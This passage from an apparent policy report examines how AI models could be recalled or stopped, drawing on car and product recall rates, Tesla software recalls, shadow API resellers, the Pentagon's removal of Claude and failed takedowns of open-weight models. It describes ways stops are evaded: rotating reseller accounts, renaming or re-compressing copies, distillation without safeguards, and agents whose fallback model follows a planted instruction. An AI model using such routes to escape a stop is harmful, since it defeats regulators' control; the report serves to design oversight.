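NHTSA's summary table seems to have two rows swapped. It gives a repair rate of 34.2% for recalls whose oldest vehicles were four to nine years old and 62.6% for recalls with older vehicles, but the detailed figures in the same report mostly fall with age. For example, among recalls issued in 2018, the rate was 63.4% where the oldest cars were 2013 models and 38.5% where they were 2008 models.

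Older recalled cars are harder to get repaired mainly because manufacturers lose track of their owners. When a car is new, the dealer knows who bought it and sees it again for warranty work. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles have a new owner or address every year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not have been receiving its notices. Other owners receive the notice but don't get the repair, and in a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as the main reason.

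The three factors are hard to separate. The Takata recalls involved old cars and a severe shortage of replacement parts, and they affected some manufacturers more than others. Mercedes-Benz had completed 70.2% of repairs in its other recalls but only 12.2% of its Takata repairs by the fifth quarter, so a ranking of manufacturers partly reflects which of them had bought Takata's air bags. NHTSA warns against concluding that one manufacturer outperformed another. Its statistical model, which uses only these three factors, came within ten percentage points of the actual rate in 61% of 3,297 recalls. Much of the variation must therefore come from other causes, such as how dangerous owners believe the fault to be.

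The Takata case also shows that persistent outreach can substantially raise the completion rate. NHTSA required the manufacturers to do far more than in a normal recall. They contacted owners at least monthly through several channels and offered free towing, loaner cars and repairs at the owner's home. The completion rate eventually reached almost 80%, according to GAO. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced two to three times as many repairs as the manufacturers' own notices, apparently because owners trusted them more. In Virginia, emails from a toll-road operator, which had current contact details and no interest in selling cars, did eight to ten times better than other methods.

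### Household products: 65% overall, 6% in people's homes

CPSC staff analyzed 865 closed consumer product cases and found an overall correction rate (the agency's term for the completion rate) of 65%, according to Williams's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018). This is slightly higher than the figure for cars, but it covers every stage of distribution, including goods that were still in a warehouse or shop when the recall began. For products that consumers already had, the average was around 6%, according to the CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts 2018* (2018).

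A hypothetical recall of 1,000 units shows how both figures can be right. Suppose 700 units are unsold and the company recovers 90% of them (630), while consumers hold the other 300 and return 6% (18). The company recovers 648 units in total, or about 65%. Under the AI Act's definitions, recovering the 630 unsold units would be a withdrawal, and only the return of the other 18 would be a recall. Publishing only the 65% figure would make the recall look far more effective than it was for the people already exposed to the hazard.

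The consumer rate rose with the price of the product, from about 4% for items under $20 to about 32% for those at $10,000 or more. Products priced between $1,000 and $4,999 were an exception, at 15%, because of a single recall of about 1.6 million products. Without that recall, their rate would have been about 33%. Price probably matters because people will go to more trouble for a refund on an expensive item and are less likely to have thrown it away.

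Products the staff judged higher-risk had lower correction rates than those with little or no hazard. In three of the cases, people died after the recall was announced.

#### How much of the gap is discarded products

Industry and consumer groups disagree about how to interpret the 6%. At the CPSC's 2017 workshop on recalls, the lawyer Charles Samuels said the agency was using the wrong measure. He wanted it to estimate how many products people still use and how much of the hazard is gone, taking into account owners who throw the product away, repair it themselves or use it more carefully. Consumer Federation of America (2018) and five other groups suspected that the figure is low because most owners never hear about the recall.

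There is evidence that the correction rate errs in both directions. In a report to Congress on 32 recalls, the CPSC said the rate probably underestimates how well recall notices work. About 25% of the consumers believed to be using the products had contacted the company. That is much higher than the 6% correction rate, but it comes from a different set of recalls, and someone who contacts a company has not necessarily stopped using the product. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) agreed that the rate can mislead for cheap goods and recommended additional measures. The rate can also be too high, because when a company mails out repair kits, the CPSC counts the requests without knowing whether anyone installed the kit. The CPSC does not always get the data either, since only 61% of companies had filed more than three-quarters of their monthly progress reports.

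The figure for children's products has the same ambiguity. The non-profit Kids In Danger reviewed the recalls of 2022 and found that 22% of the items had been returned, repaired or destroyed, WHIO-TV reported. Some of the rest must have been thrown away without anyone telling the company, so the share still in homes or childcare facilities was lower than the roughly 78% that the group's deputy director, Dev Gowda, gave. But children's products often pass from one family to the next, so many could still be in use years later.

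#### What direct notice adds

Of the factors a company can control, contacting buyers directly seems to matter most. Recalls where the company could reach all or nearly all buyers by email, letter or phone had a consumer correction rate of about 50%, compared with 6% for those announced by press release. Two recalls of personal emergency transmitters, with roughly 200,000 units each, had very high correction rates. The companies knew who their customers were, and the customers had an obvious reason to want a working alarm.

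Direct notice does not explain the whole difference. A company is more likely to have a complete list of buyers if it sells something expensive or in small numbers. One workshop participant described a recall of $8,000 bicycle frames in which the manufacturer had the names of all 425 buyers. Those buyers would probably have responded well to a press release too. Even in car recalls, where every owner is supposed to get a letter, a third of the cars go unrepaired.

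### Recalls by software update

Manufacturers can now fix some recalled cars by sending them new software over the internet (an over-the-air update), without a workshop visit. NHTSA still counts this as a recall, and its officials have told GAO that such recalls are becoming more common. These are the product recalls most similar to repairing a hosted AI model, because the company makes the repair remotely and knows which cars have received it.

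The largest example is Tesla's December 2023 recall of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, after NHTSA concluded that the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla was already sending out a software update to fix this when the recall became news, according to Teslarati's *Tesla release notes detail remedies to address NHTSA Autopilot “recall”*. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had fixed 1,821,966 of 2,031,220 cars, or 89.7%, by the first quarterly report in spring 2024. By the fifth report, when NHTSA calculated its 62.1% average, the rate was 98.4%.

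Tesla's software recalls are more fairly compared with Tesla recalls that required work on the car itself than with the industry average. Tesla's customers and cars differ from those of other manufacturers, so a comparison with the average would exaggerate the effect of the software. The table gives completion rates after eight quarters from NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* and, for Autopilot, from the quarterly report.

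| Tesla recall | Repair | Vehicles | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls | Software update | 2,031,220 | 98.8% |
| Full Self-Driving Beta | Software update | 362,758 | 96.5% |
| Low brake-fluid warning | Software update | 54,676 | 99.1% |
| Seat belt anchor | Work on the car | 15,869 | 87.4% |
| Second-row seat frame | Work on the car | 3,470 | 74.3% |

InsideEVs reported that Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system, but carried out the recall anyway. Teslarati reported that the brake-fluid recall was also a remote update, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V679* (2025) lists only 492 cars that had not received the update.

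After eight quarters, the software recalls were between 9 and 25 percentage points ahead of the other two. They also reached high completion rates much sooner. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025), the seat belt recall was at 78.6% by its fifth report, less than the Autopilot recall had reached by its first. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V130* (2026) shows the seat frame recall still at only 79.0% after eleven quarters.

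NHTSA advises against comparing rates across recalls, and five cases from one company are weak evidence. But the most obvious bias lowers the software recalls' rates. The Autopilot recall included cars from as early as 2012, and recalls of cars that old usually have low completion rates. Tesla also reported no Autopilot cars as scrapped, stolen, exported or unreachable. That is hardly plausible for two million vehicles over two years, so some of the 23,728 cars without the update have probably been off the road for a long time. Excluding those cars from the total would raise the rate above 98.8%.

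#### A completed recall can still fail

The 98.8% completion rate measures how many cars received the update, not whether the update solved the problem. Before the recall, NHTSA had identified 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, 13 of them fatal. In April 2024, when most of the cars had already been updated, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was good enough.

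Mechanical repairs can also be inadequate, but they usually take longer to carry out than to evaluate, whereas software updates usually take longer to evaluate. Tesla could update two million cars within months, but NHTSA needed crash data from after the update to judge whether drivers had become more attentive. Similarly, if an AI provider replaced a faulty model overnight, the completion rate would be perfect, but the regulator would not yet have evidence that the replacement had fixed the fault.

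### AI-enabled medical devices

Regulators have already recalled products that contain AI, mostly medical devices such as software that analyzes scans. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 such devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

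The study covers how often and how soon recalls happen, so it gives no completion rate to compare with those for cars. Its timing result is still relevant to emergency stops. If faults tend to appear in the first year, a regulator will often have to act while a product is still spreading, when an order ending new supply prevents more harm than it would later. The count of 60 devices probably understates the number with faults, because somebody has to notice an error before a recall can begin, and a scan that the software misread may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

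Medical devices should be easier to recall than household goods because the buyers are mostly hospitals and clinics, which the manufacturer knows by name and which have staff responsible for safety notices. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers under a contract with the provider is in a similar position, unlike someone who downloaded the weights anonymously.

### What follows for AI models

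A recall of a hosted AI model should have a higher completion rate than a software recall of Tesla's cars. Each car has to connect to the internet and install the update, and more than 20,000 apparently never did. The provider of a hosted model only has to change its own servers, so the completion rate depends on how many separate operators run the model and whether they all comply.

An emergency stop is harder than an update because it takes something away from users. Tesla drivers still had a working car after the update and might not even have noticed the change. The Italians who got around the ChatGPT ban in 2023 had a reason to do so that Tesla's customers lacked. A provider can reduce this problem by moving users to a safe older version, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8.

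For downloaded weights, the nearest comparison is a recall announced by press release, because nobody has a complete list of the people who hold a copy. But 6% is not a reliable prediction of the share of copies that would disappear, which could be higher. Many downloads are files that somebody tried once and forgot, and a few large companies may account for most of the use. Those companies have lawyers and would probably comply with an official order if they knew about it.

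There are also reasons to expect a model recall to work less well than a heater recall. The owner of a faulty heater is usually the person in danger, so they gain from returning it. Somebody who uses a model to write malware endangers other people, and the fault may be what makes the model useful to them. A model, unlike a heater, can be copied, so one holder who refuses to delete it can supply it to thousands of others. The number of copies may then grow after the recall, as can happen when a developer withdraws an open-weight model.

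An order's completion rate and coverage can therefore differ widely. Suppose 1,000 organizations run a downloaded model and 900 of them delete it when asked. The completion rate is 90%, but if the 100 that refuse were responsible for 60% of the harmful use, the coverage is only 40%. Car recalls may have a similar problem, since drivers who ignore a recall letter may also neglect other repairs, but it is likely to be much worse with AI models.

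One lesson from product recalls that still seems to apply to the cooperative majority of companies is to have a remedy ready. Car owners respond less well when they have to wait for a repair, and in a survey by Kids In Danger, parents were more likely to get rid of a recalled item if the company offered a refund or replacement. A developer that published repaired weights with the recall notice would probably persuade more companies to switch than one that only asked them to delete the old files.

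The other is to decide what to count before the recall starts. Download totals would make a poor denominator, because they include repeat downloads and abandoned files and miss copies passed on privately. A regulator would learn more by asking the known operators how many requests the model handled before and after the order. Those counts would also miss private copies, but they would measure use, which is what causes the harm. They would also avoid the CPSC's problem of not knowing whether a missing product is still in use or has been thrown away.

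## Stopping a model sold through clouds, resellers and other companies' products

Many commercial models reach people through a chain of companies, and a stop order may name only one of them. The order may then end all, some or none of the model's use, depending on who runs each copy.

### Following one request

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks a contract-review assistant, made by a small software firm, to check a policy. The assistant sends the request to a routing service, which passes it to a cloud platform that runs the model and sends back the answer. The provider, which developed the model, may never see the request.

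| Company | Whose requests it can refuse | Whom it knows | Bound by an order addressed to the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance company | Its own employees' | The employee, by name | No |
| Software firm | Any of its customers' | The insurance company, and perhaps the employee's account | No |
| Routing service | Any software firm's, or all requests for one model | The software firm | No |
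| Cloud platform | Everyone's, on the copy it runs | The routing service | No, but its contract with the provider may require it to act |
| Provider | Everyone's, on copies it runs | The cloud platform, and its own direct customers | Yes |

Each company checks only the credentials of the company that sends it requests. The software firm may have thousands of users, but the routing service sees a single customer. The order binds only the provider, which knows the least about who is using the model.

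An operator can stop a model completely without knowing where requests come from, because it can refuse them all. An order that bars only some people, such as minors or foreigners, depends on the companies that deal directly with users, because only they could apply it. Any of these companies that skipped the check would let all its users through. Anthropic avoided this problem with Fable 5 by cutting off all users.

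The companies in between may also have duties. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned Anthropic's customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that export controls might require them to keep foreign staff from reaching the models through internal tools and agents. It advised them to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, and to ask whether any supplier would keep sending requests to a suspended model until told to stop.

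An alias is a general name, such as "latest", that points to the newest model. A company that uses one could have started sending its data to Fable 5 without deciding to, and might not have known that the order affected it. When a model goes offline for everyone, companies find most such connections because their requests fail. If only some users lose access, requests from the rest still work, so each company has to search its own systems for these connections.

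### Who runs the copy

A model is easiest to stop when the provider runs every copy itself, including those on rented machines. Resellers then lose access to the model whether or not they cooperate, as Netlify did when its requests to Fable 5 began to fail. The provider mainly has to make sure it shuts down every version, including previews and copies under other names.

When a cloud company runs a licensed copy of a model, as AWS does on Bedrock, the provider has to ask that company to stop it. Amazon acted quickly on Fable 5, but Amazon had itself reported the fault. A cloud company that thought the order was mistaken, or feared claims from its own customers, might first ask its lawyers whether its contract with the provider required it to comply.

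Those contracts are mostly confidential, so a regulator can't easily tell in advance how strong the provider's right to demand a shutdown is. Addressing the order to the cloud company as well would be safer, but Article 93 of the AI Act doesn't expressly empower the European Commission to do that.

Copies on a customer's own machines are the hardest to stop, especially if the machines have no connection to the public internet. In November 2024, Anthropic, the software company Palantir and AWS announced a partnership to bring Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies in an environment certified for classified information, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). A provider presumably cannot see how much people use the model on such a network or shut it down remotely, so someone with authorised access would have to remove it.

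A provider could instead sell isolated customers a copy that stops working unless someone loads a new licence key every month. In an emergency, the provider would stop issuing keys. However, a lost or late key could also shut down a hospital's or army unit's copy when there was no emergency. Many customers buy isolated copies partly to avoid depending on the provider, so they would probably resist this condition.

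Ordinary retirements are much less disruptive than any of these stops. GitHub gave 32 days' notice before it removed six models from Copilot in September 2026, while users of Fable 5 got none. A month is enough to find where a program names the old model and test a replacement, though perhaps not in a hospital or a bank that has to validate every change. An emergency stop can't give that much notice without leaving the fault in place, but regulators could ask companies to prepare for one by listing where they use each model and testing a substitute.

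### Unofficial resale

Some sellers offer access to well-known models without the provider's permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs". The sellers route requests through their own accounts, get around the provider's country restrictions, and don't disclose where the answers come from.

The researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the same web addresses and identified 17 services that appeared in 187 papers. There must be more services, because this method finds only those whose customers publish their code, which companies have little reason to do and criminals have even less.

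A complete shutdown of a hosted model also stops unofficial resale, since a shadow API that passes requests to the real model loses access too. Resale is a greater threat to an order that restricts access by country or nationality. Most of the 187 papers' authors worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access, so these services were already helping people get around the kind of barrier such an order would create.

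A regulator would also struggle to find the sellers. Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the study came out. The provider can close any reseller account it recognises, but 11 of the services ran on open-source software that manages API keys and retries failed requests. If one account were closed, a seller with several could presumably switch to another within seconds.

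#### What the sellers delivered

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses for one model at one service). They sent each endpoint a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. At 11 endpoints (46%), the answers best matched a different model from the one advertised. At another three, the answers matched the advertised model but were unusually far from its official answers.

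Some of these mismatches look like fraud. Two services sold GPT-5, an expensive OpenAI model, but their answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In four of the 11 cases, though, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A seller would gain little from deliberately making that swap, so it may have redirected an old model name to whatever it had available, or the test may have been wrong.

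The researchers tested the method on six endpoints whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. A 3% false-alarm rate would explain fewer than one of the 11 mismatches. But six endpoints is a small test, and the three commercial services were chosen partly for their popularity, so the 46% may not apply to the other 14.

All three sellers passed the fingerprint check for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them and 84% through Google. The study could not establish the cause. The three services matched the answers from Google's own service at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%, possibly because they bought from the same supplier. If they did, closing one account might stop all three.

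#### Checking whether a reseller has complied

After a stop, a regulator can't rely on the names that resellers advertise. A reseller may still list the stopped model while selling something else, which is fraud but does not break the stop. It may also remove the name and keep running the model under another one, if it has access to a copy.

Fingerprinting helps, but it produces false alarms. Suppose a regulator tests 200 endpoints, 10 of which secretly run the stopped model. At the study's error rates, it would catch 9 or 10 of those and wrongly flag about six others. More than a third of the flags would be wrong, so the regulator would need a second test before it punished anyone. It would also have to repeat the tests, because a seller can change models from one day to the next.

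The method also needs a sample of the stopped model's answers for comparison, which the regulator can't collect after the provider shuts the model down. An order should therefore require the provider to save a set of answers before shutting the model down, or to keep a private copy running for tests.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how long it takes to replace a model inside other systems. The dispute was over Anthropic's limits on military use, so this wasn't an emergency stop for safety reasons. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

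| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces the designation and a six-month handover | 0 |
| March 5 | The Pentagon says it has formally notified Anthropic | 6 |
| March 17 | An official says that replacing Claude in Iran operations will take over a month to begin | 18 |
| August 27 | A federal judge strikes down the designation | 181 |
| September 10 | About 90% of classified work has moved to other models | 195 |
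| September 25 | An appeals court upholds the blacklisting | 210 |
| October 5 | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

Hegseth addressed the order mainly to customers. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* quotes it as saying that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. But Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while it handed the work over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The formal notice in March was also "effective immediately", according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), but the Pentagon went on using the product.

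The ban on contractors, read literally, would have covered Amazon, which sells cloud services to defence agencies. But Amazon was still selling Claude models in June, so the ban did not apply that broadly in practice. A regulator that forbids all dealings with a provider may unintentionally include the cloud companies it needs to carry out the stop.

#### How far the removal got

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some offices later set their own deadlines. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), citing Breaking Defense, reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic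 products by September 1.

On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that work on Maven, a military intelligence system from Palantir, had moved "months ago". The 90% was a spoken estimate, and he did not explain what he was counting.

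Genbeta, relaying a BBC investigation, reports instead that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after the end-of-August deadline. Former officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, said the military had used Claude until late September for intelligence work and operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if most Maven users had switched while some parts of the system still depended on Claude. Otherwise one account is wrong, and Michael had a reason to present the change as complete. A regulator checking whether a large organisation has removed a model should therefore ask for usage records as well as an official's estimate.

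The 220 days covered an orderly replacement, which takes much longer than switching a model off. The Pentagon was using Claude in a war and had little reason to give it up before a substitute worked. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) also describes a move to other models rather than a loss of the function. If Claude had been dangerously faulty, commanders could have disconnected it much sooner and accepted slower intelligence work. Still, any organisation that depends this heavily on a model is likely to ask for an exemption from an emergency stop, and the regulator may find it hard to refuse.

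Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. He also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. He was defending his department's decision, so this is weak evidence that the change had no drawbacks. But his advice to have several models is sound, because a customer that has already tested a second one can obey a stop with less disruption.

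#### What the courts did

Anthropic sued on March 9. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights. Lin found that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). An authority that keeps using a model after calling it dangerous gives the provider a good argument in court.

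The ruling did not resolve Anthropic's status, because the Pentagon had also designated the company under another law. Anthropic was challenging that second designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. Michael said in September that the company was still a supply-chain risk because that court had not suspended the designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on September 25 a federal appeals court, presumably the one in Washington, upheld the blacklisting from military contracts. Contractors therefore had two conflicting rulings within a month.

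The rulings had little effect on the Pentagon's own removal of Claude. Lin accepted that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it could have completed the removal even if it had lost both cases. A government can stop using a model as easily as any other customer. It needs a special legal power only to make others stop, and the courts disagreed about the measures that forced them to.

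### Coverage after an hour, a day and a month

As an invented example, suppose that 70% of a model's use is direct, through the provider's own app and API, 25% goes through clouds, and 5% runs on isolated machines. Unofficial resale needs no row of its own because it draws on the direct and cloud routes. The example makes these assumptions:

- The provider obeys the order and shuts down all direct use within an hour.
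- Cloud companies stop 40% of their share within an hour, 96% within a day and all of it within a month.
- Isolated customers do nothing on the first day and remove 40% of their share within a month.
- Harmful use has the same distribution as total use.

| Route | Share of use | Stopped after one hour | After one day | After one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Clouds | 25% | 10% | 24% | 25% |
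| Isolated machines | 5% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 94% | 97% |

The assumption about isolated machines is optimistic judging by the Pentagon, whose AI chief expected to need more than a month just to begin. It is more reasonable for a company with one isolated server and a clear warning of danger.

Suppose also that the model does one unit of harm a day and that each improvement in coverage arrives only at the end of its period. The harm in the first 30 days is then about 2 units instead of 30. Isolated machines cause 1.5 of those units, or about three-quarters, although they account for only 5% of use. If the clouds had stopped their whole share within the first hour, they would have prevented only about 0.4 units. Monthly licence keys would prevent 0.75 units, half the harm from isolated machines, if customers' renewal dates were spread evenly over the month.

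A refusal by one large cloud company would weaken the stop far more than a delay would. If a company with 15 of the clouds' 25 percentage points kept the model running, coverage after a month would be 82%, and some users of the other clouds would probably switch to that company.

Coverage also depends on where the harm occurs. Suppose the fault is bad medical advice and hospitals run many of the isolated copies. If 40% of the harmful use is direct, 35% goes through clouds and 25% is on isolated machines, the stop covers 54% of it after an hour, 74% after a day and 85% after a month. Coverage measured by the provider's traffic would still be 80% after an hour, so a regulator should ask which customers the fault affects before relying on the traffic figures.

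### What remains after the cutoff

Even if every operator complies with a stop order, *fine-tuned copies* of the model, which customers have trained further on their own data, can keep running. A provider or cloud company can shut down the copies it runs, but it could overlook some because they may have different names. The order should therefore cover every version derived from the model's weights. A copy on a customer's own machines keeps working until the customer deletes it.

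Distillation copies some of a model's abilities into a different model, which another company owns and the order does not mention. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which users found it hard to tell a language API from models trained to imitate it. Those systems were older and simpler, and a copy of an advanced model would probably be weaker. It might still have the dangerous ability without the safeguards, because classifiers are separate systems that distillation does not copy.

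Stopping a model early can prevent some of this. Suppose a company needs a million of the model's answers to train an imitation and collects 100,000 a day. If the provider stops the model after three days, the company has only 300,000 answers and perhaps a poor imitation. After ten days, a stop is too late to affect the project because the company has all the answers it needs. A regulator that wanted the imitation deleted would have to act against its owner, probably after a full investigation like the one the FTC conducted into Everalbum.

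Code and decisions the model has already produced also stay in use. If the contract-review assistant checked 50,000 policies and misread 2% of them, 1,000 policies still contain errors after the stop. The insurer can limit its review to those 50,000 if it recorded which ones the assistant checked. Otherwise, it has to look through all its policies or wait for customers to complain. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to keep records of when they suspended access and which substitute they used. A record of what the model produced before the stop would be at least as useful.

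Stopping a model does not cancel the passwords or access tokens that an agent running on it may have for email, databases and payment systems. An attacker who has copied them can still use them. The software around the agent may also switch to a fallback model and continue the same task with the same credentials. This helps if the fault was in the stopped model, but if the cause was a malicious instruction in the agent's files, the fallback model may follow it too.

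Only the account owner or the company that issued an agent's credentials can cancel them, and the model's provider often doesn't know which credentials the agent held. A stop notice for an agent should therefore tell customers to pause its tasks, cancel its credentials and check what it did with them before connecting another model.

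## Stopping a model whose weights are public

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without contacting the developer, so the developer can't stop them by closing an account or cancelling a key. A developer could ship the weights with a program that checks for a stop notice, but a user could delete the program and keep the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a proposed set of rules for deciding when to publish a model, describes the same problem for safeguards. After publication, only the model's safety training still applies, and it may not survive further training.

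An emergency stop can still make a model with public weights harder to get and use. How much this achieves depends on who runs the copies, which depends largely on the model's size.

### What an order can still reach

| Target of the order | What it can end | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Download sites | New downloads from those sites | Existing copies, and downloads from other sites |
| Companies that host the model | Use through their APIs | Use through hosts outside the authority's reach |
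| App stores | New installations of apps built on the model | Installed apps that run the model on the user's device |
| Businesses that use the model in their work | Use by those that comply | Use by people the authority cannot identify |
| The developer | Future versions | Every version already published |

Closing the main download page is most useful in the first days after release. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Most of those are probably automated or repeat downloads, but even if only one in 100 went to somebody new, about 1,000 more people would get the weights each day.

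Some distribution of open models involves no company that could obey an order to stop it. One mirror site offers open models as torrents, which users download from each other's computers, and advertises that nobody can take them down. An authority could block the site, but people would still have the files and could share them in other ways.

US law is a further obstacle. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. It is also unclear whether the Constitution protects weights as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Large hosting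 companies are the most obvious chokepoints, because many users depend on a few of them.

### Three models that outlived their removal

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. A week later somebody leaked it on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On March 20, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script for downloading the weights, and GitHub applied it to 403 repositories, mostly copies of the original (Meta, 2023). This removed a convenient way to download the weights, but the weights themselves were still available elsewhere. Users were soon running the largest version on a single data-centre chip and a smaller one on a MacBook Pro. In June, two US senators complained to Meta that the model was available to anyone in the world (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and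 Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024 but still failed to withdraw a model from circulation. Its researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded and re-uploaded it, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports. The developers apologised on April 16, in a post that Android Authority reproduced, and promised to complete the test quickly.

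Commercial hosts had also begun offering WizardLM-2. According to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, the company launched the model at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI said openly what the model was, but a regulator who searched hosts' catalogues for "WizardLM" would have missed it. DeepInfra still offered the smaller version well over a year later, judging by the advertisement for a much newer model on its *WizardLM-2-7B* page. Microsoft had published WizardLM-2 under a licence that it could not revoke, and nobody had shown the model to be dangerous, so neither company was defying anyone by hosting it. An official order that named a specific danger would probably have persuaded both to stop.

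The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after a very popular download page for it closed. Its training data included images of child sexual abuse, and criminals were using the model to make more. In late August 2024 the model disappeared from Hugging Face, where it had been downloaded over 6 million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face said it had not removed the model, and its page for an archival copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, attributes the removal to Runway, the company that created the model. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, continued to offer the original and hundreds of models derived from it.

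A volunteer's copy was on Hugging Face by early September. The site showed 3.77 million downloads for it at one point and 2.36 million later. If these are monthly figures, as they normally are on Hugging Face, the copy first had about 63% of the original's downloads and later about 39%. Closing the original page may therefore have reduced use somewhat. But the model dated from 2022 and people were moving to newer ones anyway, so the later drop in particular is weak evidence that the removal worked.

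### Mass removals in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people, which users had used to make sexual images without consent. It deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one in ten, so the ban may have made most of these models harder to obtain. This overestimates the ban's effect if other sites also received copies or if, as seems likely, users saved the most popular models first.

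Civitai had given uploaders short notice of the deletions, which also gave the archivists time to copy the models. The archivists listed the copies on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model" and built a separate website to help people find them. Some copies stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). A regulator should therefore avoid announcing a removal in advance.

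It should also send the files' hashes to other sites at the same time. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and identical files have the same hash even if their names differ. The archivists' search page used hashes to find copies. But the hash no longer matches if someone changes the file even slightly, for example by compressing it.

Some models remain available in archives after being banned or deleted from the sites that first published them. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied nearly 24,000 image models that their makers had advertised for purposes that sharing sites prohibit or restrict. In one archive, about 12% of such models had already been banned on their original platform. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined sexual models that 4chan users had shared through an archive and found that 63% had been deleted at least once from the site that first published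 them. The second figure is probably higher because people have more reason to share an archive link when the original page is gone. Neither figure is the share of deleted models that survive, because both studies started from models that were still available.

Hugging Face also removes some language models, though not consistently. In early October 2026 it took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The maker of that version had stripped out the safeguards and marketed it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that similar models from the same maker and others were still there in November. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and not the others. Its policy prohibits models designed for attacks, but a model without safeguards is not necessarily designed for attacks, and security researchers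 have legitimate uses for such models.

### Derivatives and repackaged copies

People often run a modified version of a published model, such as one that somebody has trained further, merged with another model, or compressed to use less memory. An order that names only the developer's original file would not cover these versions.

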